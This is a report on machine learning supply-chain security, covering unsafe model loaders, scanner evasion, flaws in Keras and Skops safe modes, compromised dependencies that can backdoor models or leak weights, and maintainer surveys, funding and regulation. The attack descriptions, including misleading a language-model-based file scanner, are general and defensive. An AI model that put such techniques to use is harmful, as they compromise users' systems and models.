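
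Older versions of PyTorch leave another gap. In May 2026, ONNX Runtime, a program for running models in the ONNX format, switched its last two unrestricted `torch.load()` calls to the safer `weights_only=True` setting. But the code still loads files without restriction if the installed PyTorch is too old to have the setting, according to onnxruntime's *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*.

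The restricted loader also had a flaw (CVE-2025-32434), which PyTorch 2.6 fixed by stopping `torch.load` from passing a file to a different loader when the restriction is on. A user on PyTorch's developer forum asked whether copying this fix into version 2.1.2 would be enough, so at least one project was still tied to a much older release.

### Code that comes with a model

A safe file format doesn't protect a user who also runs Python code from the same repository. Transformers runs such code when `trust_remote_code` is on. The option exists because researchers keep inventing architectures that the library doesn't yet include. Without it, users would have to write the missing code themselves.

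*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include important models such as DeepSeek-R1. The number of new repositories with custom code grew from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanning tools on the code and found many weaknesses but no clear evidence of malware. The most common finding by far was the use of `assert`, an ordinary Python statement for checking assumptions. Most of the malware scanner's matches were for a 3D graphics file format. So the main danger is what an attacker could add later, for example after taking over a trusted account.

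The study also covered more than 600 developer discussions. Many users thought the option only allowed loading a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning the model to a fixed revision, which is a separate safeguard. Some developers wanted the library's maintainers to take over the custom code so that nobody would need the option. The code would then go through the library's own review, but the maintainers would have to look after it.

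### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools, including PickleScan, which looks for dangerous imports in pickle files. Malicious models are rare, but one earlier study found 91 on Hugging Face in three months.

Harmless and malicious files often import the same functions, which makes them hard for the scanner to tell apart. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's results for 8,859 recent pickle files and found about a third labeled "caution" and 21 labeled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found every one harmless. Most were object-detection models made with Ultralytics' software, which uses a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. Users who see a few of these false warnings will probably start ignoring them.

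Scanners also miss attacks. PickleScan, ModelScan and a third scanner all failed to open seven test files that packed the pickle in an unusual way, although the machine learning libraries would have loaded them. ModelScan opened two further malicious files but passed both because they disguised which function they would import.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that works through a file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then uses a language model to assess whether the behavior looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The result is promising, but the team chose the test files and had designed the tool around some of the same attacks. An attacker who knows about the language model could also try to mislead it.

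### Flaws in loaders described as safe

A safetensors file leaves out the model's architecture, and some developers want everything in one file. Keras and Skops (which saves models made with scikit-learn, a library of older machine learning methods) both offer this, with protections against malicious files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those protections work.

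They compared the documentation of five popular libraries and five model-sharing sites. They then searched the source code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code its author chose.

Keras describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for structured data, and its "safe mode" is meant to block code embedded in model files. But a file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it. The developers responded by allowing only functions from trusted modules, mainly Keras itself. Researchers then used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when loading files in its older format.

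Two of the three flaws in Skops arose because the library checked one part of the file and acted on another. The third was in its tool for writing model descriptions. If a file wasn't in the expected format, the tool switched to an unsafe loader without telling the user. The developers of Keras and Skops fixed all six flaws.

The problem came from using the JSON text to choose which functions to call. JSON itself can't run code, and neither can safetensors. Digregorio and colleagues didn't test safetensors, but a file that holds only numbers gives its author no way to choose which functions are called.

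With Hugging Face's permission, researchers uploaded their attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe".

The study also included a survey in which participants saw four short programs for loading a shared model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about security. The results cover the 53 participants who had loaded or shared models before.

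| Setting in the program | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

The participants were right that the restricted settings are safer, but many seem to have taken "safe" literally. Google's security team told the researchers that safe mode isn't reliable enough to count as a security boundary. Both unrestricted settings allow a file to run code, yet far fewer participants worried about PyTorch's, probably because `weights_only=False` doesn't sound like a warning. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the drop from 44 to 8 is too large to be chance.

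### Packages that alter each other

Even if a model file is harmless, the packages that use it can interfere with it, because Python lets packages change each other's functions and variables. Gao and colleagues showed how a compromised dependency could use this to weaken a model without doing anything that ordinary security tools look for, such as opening sensitive files or contacting an unknown server.

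They describe several possible attacks. The dependency could make an image classifier return the attacker's chosen answer whenever a few pixels have secret values. It could replace a secure method of shrinking images with one that is easier to fool. It could distort the confidence scores that a defence uses to detect someone probing the model. It could also hide the model's weights in the images it generates, at about 24 KB per 256-by-256-pixel image. At that rate, copying 1 GB of weights would take about 41,000 images, so this only threatens services that let one customer generate very many images.

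These are demonstrations in short pieces of code, and Gao and colleagues don't report anyone using them in a real attack. A criminal who controls a dependency can make money faster by stealing passwords, as the LiteLLM attackers did. The demonstrations matter most for models that someone has a particular reason to fool, such as a filter for banned images.

A program cannot protect itself by regularly comparing its functions with trusted copies, because the malicious package can also replace the comparison function or the stored values it uses. A separate program could inspect the first program's memory from outside, but Gao and colleagues consider this too complicated.

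Gao and colleagues propose examining the source code of every direct and transitive dependency for attempts to overwrite another package's functions or variables. Engineers who know both security and machine learning would then judge each case. Packages rarely have a good reason to do this, so the list should be short. But an attacker could hide the overwriting in compiled code and not publish the source, as Gao and colleagues point out. A lock file would at least limit the work to packages whose versions have changed.

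### Separate processes, sandboxes and compiled code

Gao and colleagues also encourage security-critical applications to move from Python to compiled languages. This would make overwriting harder, but it wouldn't separate the packages by itself, because a C++ library can still write anywhere in the memory of the program that loads it. Rust prevents this by default, though programmers can turn the protection off for parts of their code. Rewriting a project also takes a lot of work, and most researchers would still want to use it from Python.

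Separate processes provide real isolation, because the operating system normally stops one from changing another's memory. An application could keep the model in one process, prepare images in another and pass only the finished images between them. The slowdown can be small, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 600 KB in the usual number format, and a modern computer copies that in well under a millisecond. The bigger drawback is the extra work of writing code to connect the processes and dealing with crashes in either one. A compromised image-preparation process could still send the model a bad image.

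A sandbox that cuts off the network and hides stored passwords is a good defence against malicious pickle files and custom model code, which are usually written to steal something. But it does not protect against the attacks Gao and colleagues describe if the model and the malicious package are in the same sandbox.

Sandboxes can also interfere with legitimate work. Siddiq and colleagues found developers who couldn't deploy models with custom code on managed services such as Amazon's SageMaker, partly because of restrictions on what the code could do. It takes less work to open an old pickle model once, in a sandbox without network access or credentials, and save its weights as safetensors. The model then no longer needs a sandbox, provided that a trusted library already implements its architecture.

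### Why the file format spread and sandboxing did not

Hugging Face could change the format largely by itself, because it ran the main site for sharing models, maintained the most popular library for loading them and wrote the converter. Most users didn't have to learn anything, and many got faster loading.

*Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared safetensors and pickle on 11 models. Safetensors files were 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast to read, which saved about six seconds on the largest file (18 GiB). Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast at writing files of about 1 GiB or more. Faster reading matters more for model sharing, since a publisher writes the file once and many people read it. Programs can also load part of a safetensors file, which saves memory. One developer in Casey and colleagues' study said the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" but in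 the speed.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, however. PyTorch's restricted loader offers no speed benefit and breaks some models, yet it reached everyone who upgraded and didn't turn it off. In both cases, a few maintainers made the change on behalf of everybody else.

Nobody has done this for sandboxing. None of the five model-sharing platforms that Siddiq and colleagues examined fully isolates a model's custom code, and only six of the fifty projects that Gao and colleagues studied discussed isolation often enough to be counted. A default sandbox would be much harder to design than a file format. Nearly every model needs to store numbers, but programs differ in which files, networks and graphics processors they need, so any single set of restrictions would break many of them. Transformers could start with something narrower, such as running a model's custom code in a separate process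 without network access, but its maintainers would then have to handle complaints from users whose models stopped working.

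## What maintainers say stops them

Fear of complaints may be one reason Transformers has no default sandbox, but that is a guess from outside the project. Researchers have asked maintainers of other open-source software why they leave safeguards unused. One of the most detailed studies is *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025).

The researchers recruited maintainers through GitHub's Advisory Database, a public list of known vulnerabilities, so all the participants had dealt with a vulnerability in their own project. Between April and July 2024, 80 maintainers answered an online survey, listing in their own words the tools they used, the difficulties they had and the improvements they wanted. The researchers also interviewed 22 of them for about 52 minutes each. The team sorted the answers into 37 aspects. Of the 80 maintainers, 62 had worked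 in the industry for at least ten years, but 51 had no security background, and 49 had no funding for their projects.

### Dependencies and GitHub's security features

The general difficulty that maintainers named most often was trust in the supply chain, which 36 of the 80 listed. Most of them meant routine problems with dependencies rather than attacks. Twenty described the burden of keeping up with new versions and vulnerabilities, and 12 described dependencies that nobody maintained or that were slow to publish fixes. One interviewee worried about people planting vulnerabilities on purpose, as a maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils had done after two years on the project.

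Lack of understanding came next, with 35 mentions, followed by lack of time (25) and lack of resources (23). Half of the 22 interviewees were the only maintainer of their project.

Ayala and colleagues also asked about GitHub's security features, such as Dependabot, code scanning and a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The most common complaint, from 39 people, was that these features didn't automate enough. Many wanted dependencies to update automatically, and five interviewees were happy to automate as many of the merges as possible. One said of automated pull requests, "I don't even really test it."

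Automatic merging saves time and fixes known vulnerabilities sooner, but it would also let in a malicious release like LiteLLM's before anyone had looked at it. Dependabot's three-day wait reduces this risk for routine updates.

Maintainers gave these reasons for not using the features at all:

| Reason | Survey (of 80) | Interviews (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know about them | 33 | 12 |
| Too complex to set up or use | 26 | 7 |
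| Seemed unnecessary | 23 | 6 |
| Worry about the project's reputation | 11 | 4 |
| Hard to find on GitHub | 8 | 6 |
| Lack of motivation | 5 | 4 |
| Unsure what they do | 4 | 2 |

One interviewee, whose project had had eight officially catalogued vulnerabilities, learned about private reporting through the study and planned to look into it. Of the 23 maintainers who found the security features unnecessary, 16 thought their project wasn't important enough to need them. Another interviewee felt an incentive to understate the severity of vulnerabilities because serious ones make a project look bad.

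The counts are rough because people listed whatever came to mind, so a maintainer who didn't mention time may still have been short of it. Asking why someone doesn't use a feature also makes little sense if they have never heard of it, and some of the 33 may have been describing other maintainers. More importantly for supply-chain security, these features mostly help with finding and reporting accidental flaws, so the answers are only indirect evidence about why maintainers don't use lock files or isolated builds.

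*An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (2026) covers supply-chain checks more directly, though its survey had only 13 respondents. It studies an open-source community that writes firmware, the software that starts a computer. Respondents mostly checked their dependencies by hand, by reading code, following vulnerability announcements and keeping their own records. They said the main obstacles were complicated dependencies, poor tools and a lack of standard metadata. Machine learning projects plausibly face all three, and they have even more trouble describing their packages in a standard way.

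### Why projects don't ask about each other's laptops

The malicious mistralai release began with a developer's compromised device, which no setting in the project's repository could have protected. Klivan, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Everyone for Themselves?*, interviewed 20 experienced contributors to critical open-source projects about how they secured their own computers and credentials. The contributors generally cared about security, but their projects rarely discussed or enforced such practices. An open-source project has little power over a volunteer's own machine, unlike a company, which can tell its employees how to set up a work laptop.

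Klivan and colleagues found that trust, respect and politeness discouraged people from sharing what they knew about security. Asking a longtime colleague whether they keep an upload token in a text file can sound like an accusation.

One maintainer interviewed by Ayala and colleagues said that everyone maintaining the project logged in to the email account for vulnerability reports with the same password. The interviewee supposed that this wasn't very secure, but explained that "we all trust each other as maintainers". The maintainers knew enough to do better, and separate logins would have taken little money or effort.

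### What is known about machine learning developers

There seems to be no published survey or interview study in which maintainers of open-source machine learning projects explain why they do or don't use supply-chain safeguards. The closest evidence comes from a study of what developers in such projects write and from interviews with people who build models for companies.

For the first of these, Nguyen and colleagues started from models on Hugging Face, followed links to their GitHub repositories and collected about 2.2 million discussions. They used a language model trained for the task to identify 312,868 that concerned security, or about 14%. Gao and colleagues' models had flagged only 1.40% of PyTorch's threads, but that study looked for safeguards against supply-chain attacks. Nguyen and colleagues defined security much more broadly, including crashes and running out of memory.

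They then read a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. The most common group of problems was incompatibility between files, frameworks or machines, which appeared in about 35% of the posts. Insecure dependencies came up in 24%, as did solutions involving dependencies. When a package had a known vulnerability, developers usually upgraded, removed or replaced it, and some suggested checking hashes or signatures in installation scripts.

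Developers also discussed sandboxes, but few adopted them, which the study attributes to their complexity. This fits Ladisa and colleagues' survey, in which specialists gave code isolation a high cost rating. But the explanation is the researchers' interpretation of the posts, and a maintainer who dropped the idea because no user had asked for it may not have said why. A much easier response was to add a warning to the documentation, as developers did for the Transformers function that loads models, but this leaves users to protect themselves.

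Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site, for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023). They asked about defences against attacks on models, such as images altered to fool a classifier or tampered training data. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

One participant regarded computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields". Another knew about altered inputs but wrongly believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems. A third thought a proper defence would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Responsibility was often unclear, and some participants assumed the security team or the web developers would deal with the problem. Several wanted popular libraries to include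 the defences so they could simply import them.

Mink and colleagues studied company employees and freelancers, and most of the defences they asked about have nothing to do with packages or build servers, so applying their findings to open-source maintainers is an inference. This is reasonable for researchers who publish the code behind a paper, since many have training similar to that of the people Mink and colleagues studied. It is weaker for the people who publish PyTorch's releases, who may be more like the security-minded contributors Klivan and colleagues interviewed.

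### Cost, incentive or knowledge

Most of these reasons can be sorted into the three barriers, but few of them fit only one:

| Stated reason | Most obvious barrier | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Cost | Incentive: other work matters more to the maintainer |
| Too complex to set up | Cost | Knowledge: good instructions might make it quick |
| Never heard of it | Knowledge | Incentive: the maintainer had no reason to look |
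| The project isn't important enough | Incentive | Knowledge: the maintainer underestimates who depends on it |
| Somebody else's job | Incentive | Knowledge: the developer doesn't see how their own work affects security |
| It would be rude to ask | None of the three | – |

Lack of time is the hardest reason to interpret. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study said that projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses", but also that protecting models was the security programmer's job and "not my problem". Given a longer deadline, this participant might have used the extra time to make the model more accurate instead of more secure.

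"Too busy" can mean different things in different projects. LiteLLM's maintainers could truthfully have said in February 2026 that they were too busy to rebuild their release pipeline, but they found the time after the March attack. A volunteer who maintains a library alone in the evenings can't drop other work as easily.

Inferring maintainers' reasons from what their projects do is no more reliable than asking them. Hegewald and Beyer attribute the missing safeguards in research software to a lack of knowledge, but developers who knew about all of these safeguards and saw no benefit to themselves would have omitted them too.

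In Ayala and colleagues' survey, 39 people wanted help analyzing and prioritizing vulnerabilities, 37 wanted help setting up security features, and 32 wanted money reserved for security. Help with setup would reduce both the time and the knowledge required, so its popularity doesn't show which of these maintainers lacked. One interviewee proposed a single button to "enable best practices", and another wanted simple features turned on by default. Either would help both busy maintainers and those who had never heard of the features, which suggests that a remedy can work even if we don't know which they lack.

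### The load of AI-written vulnerability reports

Maintainers' claim that they lack time has become much more plausible since 2025, because AI has made vulnerability reports easy to write, but people still have to check them. The best figures come from curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. It isn't a machine learning project, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes them regularly.

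In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. According to Stenberg (2025), about 20% were "AI slop", or worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four submissions. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities.

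The reports then got better, which made the workload worse. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to around 16% by April, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*. A rough calculation for one week shows the change:

- First half of 2025: 2 reports × 5% = 0.1 vulnerabilities
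- Spring 2026: 7 reports × 16% ≈ 1.1 vulnerabilities

Reports of genuine vulnerabilities in curl rose from one every ten weeks to about one a week. Other reports tripled, from 1.9 to 5.9 a week, and these also took time because many described ordinary bugs. Maintainers can close a false report once somebody has disproved it, but a real vulnerability needs a fix and a published advisory.

Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks before security reports increased. He was now spending almost every day on them, ahead of all other work on the project. In his case, "no time" clearly means a real shortage of time, because he is paid to work on curl and cares a great deal about its security.

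The overload has also led curl to give up a safeguard, the private handling of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities. Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled these in public so that more people can help, while more serious ones stay private. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, and calls the change part of a survival strategy.

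Python itself is under similar pressure, which matters to almost every machine learning project. hugovk (2026) reports in *Security: line goes up* that CPython, Python's main implementation, had fewer than 20 published vulnerabilities in every year from 2007 to 2024. The projected total for 2026 is around 65. The security team also has to read the many reports that turn out to be ordinary bugs or nothing at all, which that total excludes.

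curl's experience may be extreme. Liu, Lyu and colleagues examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, including some in machine learning, and found signs of AI use in 0.7% of those from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. In contrast, Stenberg wrote that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl had received in recent months. The figures measure different things, since most bugs aren't vulnerabilities and many projects receive security reports privately. The study also can't count AI use that leaves no trace in the discussion.

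Maintainers also have more code to review. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed over two million issues and pull requests from 294 projects, interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software. In 2025, the number of pull requests rose and maintainers merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% lower than expected from earlier trends. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes that year.

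The extra work of reviewing AI-written submissions could weaken supply-chain safeguards directly. PyTorch requires somebody to approve test runs for outside contributors, so each additional pull request makes that rule harder to follow. A commenter quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people were building up realistic GitHub profiles to carry out supply-chain attacks. The researchers who broke into PyTorch's build machines qualified as contributors by correcting a single typo, and a tired reviewer is less likely to question a helpful stranger's motives. No study has yet measured whether projects with more AI-written submissions neglect their safeguards.

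### How much of the work AI can do

AI tools also do some of the maintainers' work. By May 2026, AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, according to Stenberg. AI reports often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard to produce. Automated reviewers regularly find mistakes in proposed changes after people have stopped finding any, though Stenberg says they can't replace human reviewers.

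Maintainers in general have started to use AI too. In Liu, Lyu and colleagues' sample, the share of maintainers' replies with visible AI involvement rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.40% in 2026. They used it mostly to investigate code and suggest fixes. They still have to check the results. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of the others.

On 5 November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. The scanner had found real problems in 41 cases (91%), but most were far less serious than claimed. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a person still had to work through a long report and write the fix, and 11 of the bugs were outstanding when Stenberg described the results.

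Most of this help is with accidental flaws in code, not with tasks such as revoking an old upload token or moving a release job to a separate machine. AI coding tools could probably help with some of those tasks too, since pinning a workflow's actions or setting up Trusted Publishing takes only a few lines of configuration. That would be useful to the 26 maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' 2024 survey who found security features too complex, but less useful to the 23 who thought they didn't need them.

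## Who pays for security and who can require it

A maintainer who sees no reason to adopt a safeguard may be right as far as their own interests go. Suppose a volunteer maintains a library with 50,000 users and could vet its dependencies in four hours a month. Suppose this lowers the chance of a malicious release by one percentage point a year, and that such a release would cost the average user $30 in lost time and replaced keys. If the volunteer's time is worth $50 an hour, the sums are as follows (all the numbers are illustrative):

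- Cost to the maintainer: 4 × 12 × $50 = $2,400 a year
- Saving for each user: 1% × $30 = $0.30 a year
- Saving for all users: 50,000 × $0.30 = $15,000 a year

The vetting is worth about six times what it costs, but the maintainer bears the whole cost and receives none of the $15,000 benefit. Economists call a benefit that goes to other people an externality. The users can't easily fund the vetting themselves, because 8,000 of them would have to pay their full 30 cents to cover the cost, and each would do better to let the others pay. A larger funder could pay the maintainer, a platform could refuse to publish packages without the safeguard, or a law could make the companies that profit from the software responsible for its security.

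### Whether paid maintainers do more

Tidelift (2024) surveyed more than 400 open-source maintainers, 60% of whom were unpaid. Paid maintainers were more likely to follow nearly every practice in the survey:

| Practice | Paid | Unpaid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| Static analysis (automatic checks of the source code) | 75% | 59% | 16 |
| Fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% | 16 |
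| A plan for receiving security reports | 66% | 43% | 23 |
| Secrets management | 58% | 39% | 19 |
| Reproducible and verifiable builds | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| Review by more than one person | 53% | 27% | 26 |
| A defined process for managing dependencies | 50% | 33% | 17 |
| Signed releases with provenance | 50% | 28% | 22 |

Tidelift sells companies a service that pays maintainers to follow such practices, so it benefits from this result. The comparison also doesn't show that pay caused the difference. The largest gap is for review by more than one person, which a project can only do if it has several active maintainers. Such projects probably attract money more easily.

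Tidelift requires certain security practices of the maintainers it pays, and 19% of maintainers reported income from it. If that is a share of everyone surveyed, Tidelift was paying almost half of the paid maintainers. The survey answers of those Tidelift paid partly reflect whether they kept to their contracts.

The gaps between paid and unpaid maintainers also change a lot from year to year. Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands* reports that in Tidelift's 2023 survey, 77% of paid maintainers and 47% of unpaid ones had reproducible builds, a gap of 30 points. A year later the gap was 8 points. It is unlikely that so many paid maintainers abandoned reproducible builds within a year, so the two surveys probably reached different people or counted differently. The 2023 figures may include practices that maintainers only planned to adopt.

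Paying maintainers plausibly helps security, because it gives them more time to work on their projects. In 2023, 81% of professional maintainers spent more than 20 hours a week on their projects, compared with 7% of unpaid hobbyists.

Tidelift's Chris Grams writes in *Paid maintainers are significantly more likely to implement critical security practices* that 75% of maintainers either already sign their releases or would consider it for pay, and that workload holds many of them back more than lack of understanding does. But maintainers who say they would consider signing may not do it. In the same survey, 40% of maintainers hadn't heard of any of the security standards and initiatives listed, and only 23% knew of SLSA, so many of them would need instructions as well as money.

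Paying maintainers also won't work in every case, since 16% of those in the 2024 survey were unpaid and wanted to stay that way. In 2023, among maintainers who had no plans to meet industry security standards, 38% said they lacked time and 37% said nobody was paying them to do it.

### Where the money for security goes

Much of the new money comes from AI and cloud companies, which depend heavily on open-source Python software. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS contributed $2.5 million. Two of the foundation's programs, OpenSSF and the grant-maker Alpha-Omega, manage the money. By then, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million, an average of somewhat under $300,000 each.

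PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and much of its security work depends on gifts like these:

- AWS gave $144,000 to create the post of PyPI safety and security engineer for one year, according to PyPI's blog.
- Alpha-Omega now supports that post and the foundation's security developer, as PyPI acknowledges. It has sponsored the developer since May 2023, according to the Python Software Foundation. An early commitment was $400,000, according to OpenSSF.
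- Anthropic is giving $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security, as the Python Software Foundation announced. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* reports that the plans include tools to review every upload to PyPI automatically.

The foundation's annual budget is under $6 million, so Anthropic's gift equals at least an eighth of it each year. That is a large share to lose if the company stops giving. Public money has proved unreliable too. Willison (2025) reports in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that the foundation turned down a US government grant for Python security because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programs.

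Less of this money goes directly to machine learning projects. Alpha-Omega paid for a security audit of vLLM, a program for serving language models, and announced its completion in October 2026. Maintainers then have to fix the flaws an audit finds. This was easier for PyPI after its second audit, which produced 14 findings, because Alpha-Omega was already paying the engineer who dealt with them. Individual maintainers seldom receive foundation money, and only 3% of those in Tidelift's survey had received any.

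### PyPI's two-factor rule

A registry can require a safeguard without paying anyone to adopt it. PyPI has offered two-factor authentication since 2019, and in July 2022 it announced that maintainers of the most downloaded 1% of projects would have to use it. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) reports 3,818 such projects and 8,218 accounts. Google paid for 4,000 free hardware keys. Since 1 January 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes or manages a package (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*).

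Use of two-factor authentication on PyPI rose about fivefold, from more than 28,000 accounts that had turned it on voluntarily by July 2022 to more than 140,000 users by August 2024, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). The second figure includes about 80% of the users who had logged in since January. The rest can't do anything on PyPI until they set it up. GitHub was introducing a similar requirement in the same period, so PyPI's rule was not the only cause of the increase. Grams reports that the share of maintainers using two-factor authentication rose from 54% to 71% between Tidelift's 2023 and 2024 surveys, and links this to GitHub's requirement.

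The rule also cost little. The AWS-funded engineer completed the rollout in a few months, alongside other work. The $144,000 is about a dollar for each user with two-factor authentication, not counting the earlier grant and the volunteers' time that went into building the login system. The same money would pay for the vetting in the example above at only 60 projects.

Maintainers objected to the rule. Markus Unterwaditzer deleted the package atomicwrites from PyPI in protest, which threatened to break the tests of many other projects. PyPI later restored it at Unterwaditzer's request. Ronacher (2022), in *Congratulations*, accepted that two-factor authentication is sensible but objected in principle to PyPI giving maintainers extra work because their packages had become critical. Ronacher argued that maintainers don't choose this, since it depends on how many people install the package. Ronacher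 also feared that PyPI might later require signed releases or quick replies to security reports, and wanted the companies that use a package to vet each version and share the results instead.

Bennett (2022) replied in *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions* that most maintainers are also users, and that a compromised package would badly hurt community projects with little money. Bennett also pointed out that volunteers do much of PyPI's work. If nobody may demand anything of a volunteer, package authors can't demand that PyPI keep its old rules.

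PyPI (2023) argued that individual developers are more exposed to supply-chain attacks than companies, which can hire people to vet their dependencies and clean up after an attack, and may have insurance. It was responding to another objection, that supply-chain security only matters to companies. It acknowledged that the two-factor authentication rule makes people obtain a key or an app, and that some will lock themselves out. In 2025, PyPI handled 2,221 account recovery requests, about six a day, though not all of them involved two-factor authentication (PyPI, 2025).

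Ronacher was partly right about where the rule would lead. In 2022 PyPI had no plans to extend it beyond the top 1% of projects, but within a year it decided to cover every maintainer. It has not, however, required signing or set deadlines for replies. Extending the rule to everyone also removed the grounds for complaining that PyPI was penalizing success.

PyPI says the rule has drastically reduced the risk of account takeovers, but doesn't give the number of takeovers before and after. A second factor doesn't protect stored upload tokens, and attackers stole one from LiteLLM in March 2026. A convincing fake login page can also capture a code from an authenticator app, so PyPI now asks for email confirmation when someone uses such a code to log in from a new device. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a second factor that resists phishing, such as a hardware key.

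Registry rules only work for safeguards that the registry can check. PyPI can check whether an account has two-factor authentication, and could in principle require attestations, but it can't check whether a maintainer read the changes in a dependency before updating it. Vetting therefore depends on someone being paid or legally required to do it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, creates such a duty for companies. It applies to software and connected devices supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the software is free. It treats open-source publishers differently depending on whether they make money from their software. The classifications in the table are likely but not official.

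| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Likely machine learning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act | People who publish software without making money from it, and people who contribute to someone else's project | None | A volunteer's library, the code behind a research paper |
| Open-source steward | Foundations and other organizations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without selling it | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting; no fines | The PyTorch Foundation, for PyTorch, vLLM and safetensors |
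| Manufacturer | Companies that make money from the software | Secure design, security updates, a list of components, reporting; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | LiteLLM and Ultralytics, which sell commercial versions or licences |

Some companies are hard to classify under the Act. Hugging Face gives the Transformers library away but sells services for running models. The Act's introductory text counts software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for earning money from other services. That could make Hugging Face the manufacturer of Transformers, but the company might argue that it is only a steward. Google's position with TensorFlow is similar. The Act doesn't treat hosting alone as supplying a product, so PyPI and GitHub aren't responsible for a package just because they host it.

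Donations don't make a project commercial if the maintainer isn't trying to make a profit, but selling technical support for more than it costs to provide can. A volunteer who starts earning money this way could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, which complicates efforts to improve security by paying maintainers.

The Act may help volunteers most through the companies that use their work. A manufacturer has to check the open-source components in its product. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it has to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This moves part of the work to a business that benefits from the package. But the Act doesn't require the company to pay the maintainer, and a company could meet its duty partly by sending volunteers long questionnaires.

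The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start later:

- **11 September 2026:** Manufacturers have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, within 24 hours of learning of them. A fuller report is due within 72 hours.
- **11 December 2027:** The remaining duties begin, including those of stewards.

An incident counts as severe if it puts, or could put, malicious code into a product. The October attack on LiteLLM met this definition and came less than six weeks after the reporting duty began. If LiteLLM sells its enterprise version in the EU, it had to report the attack. The duties that might prevent such attacks do not take effect for another year, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

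### LiteLLM's private registry

A company that sells an open-source product can pay for security from its revenue, but its customers push it to release quickly. They notice a missing feature or an unfixed bug much sooner than an old key that still works. On 3 September 2026, LiteLLM merged a fix for a bug that could use up a server's memory. Two days later it labelled version 1.100.0 stable without the fix, and one enterprise customer then had two waves of crashes, according to LiteLLM's incident report. The following month, a push for more releases led the team to relax its approval rule.

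Customers can also affect who receives a security fix first. On 6 October, LiteLLM finished a fix for a critical vulnerability that could let an outsider take control of the gateway. The company set up a private registry for enterprise customers and kept the fix out of its public releases until 27 October. LiteLLM (2026) then announced a permanent private registry for the most severe vulnerabilities, and that registry has since opened.

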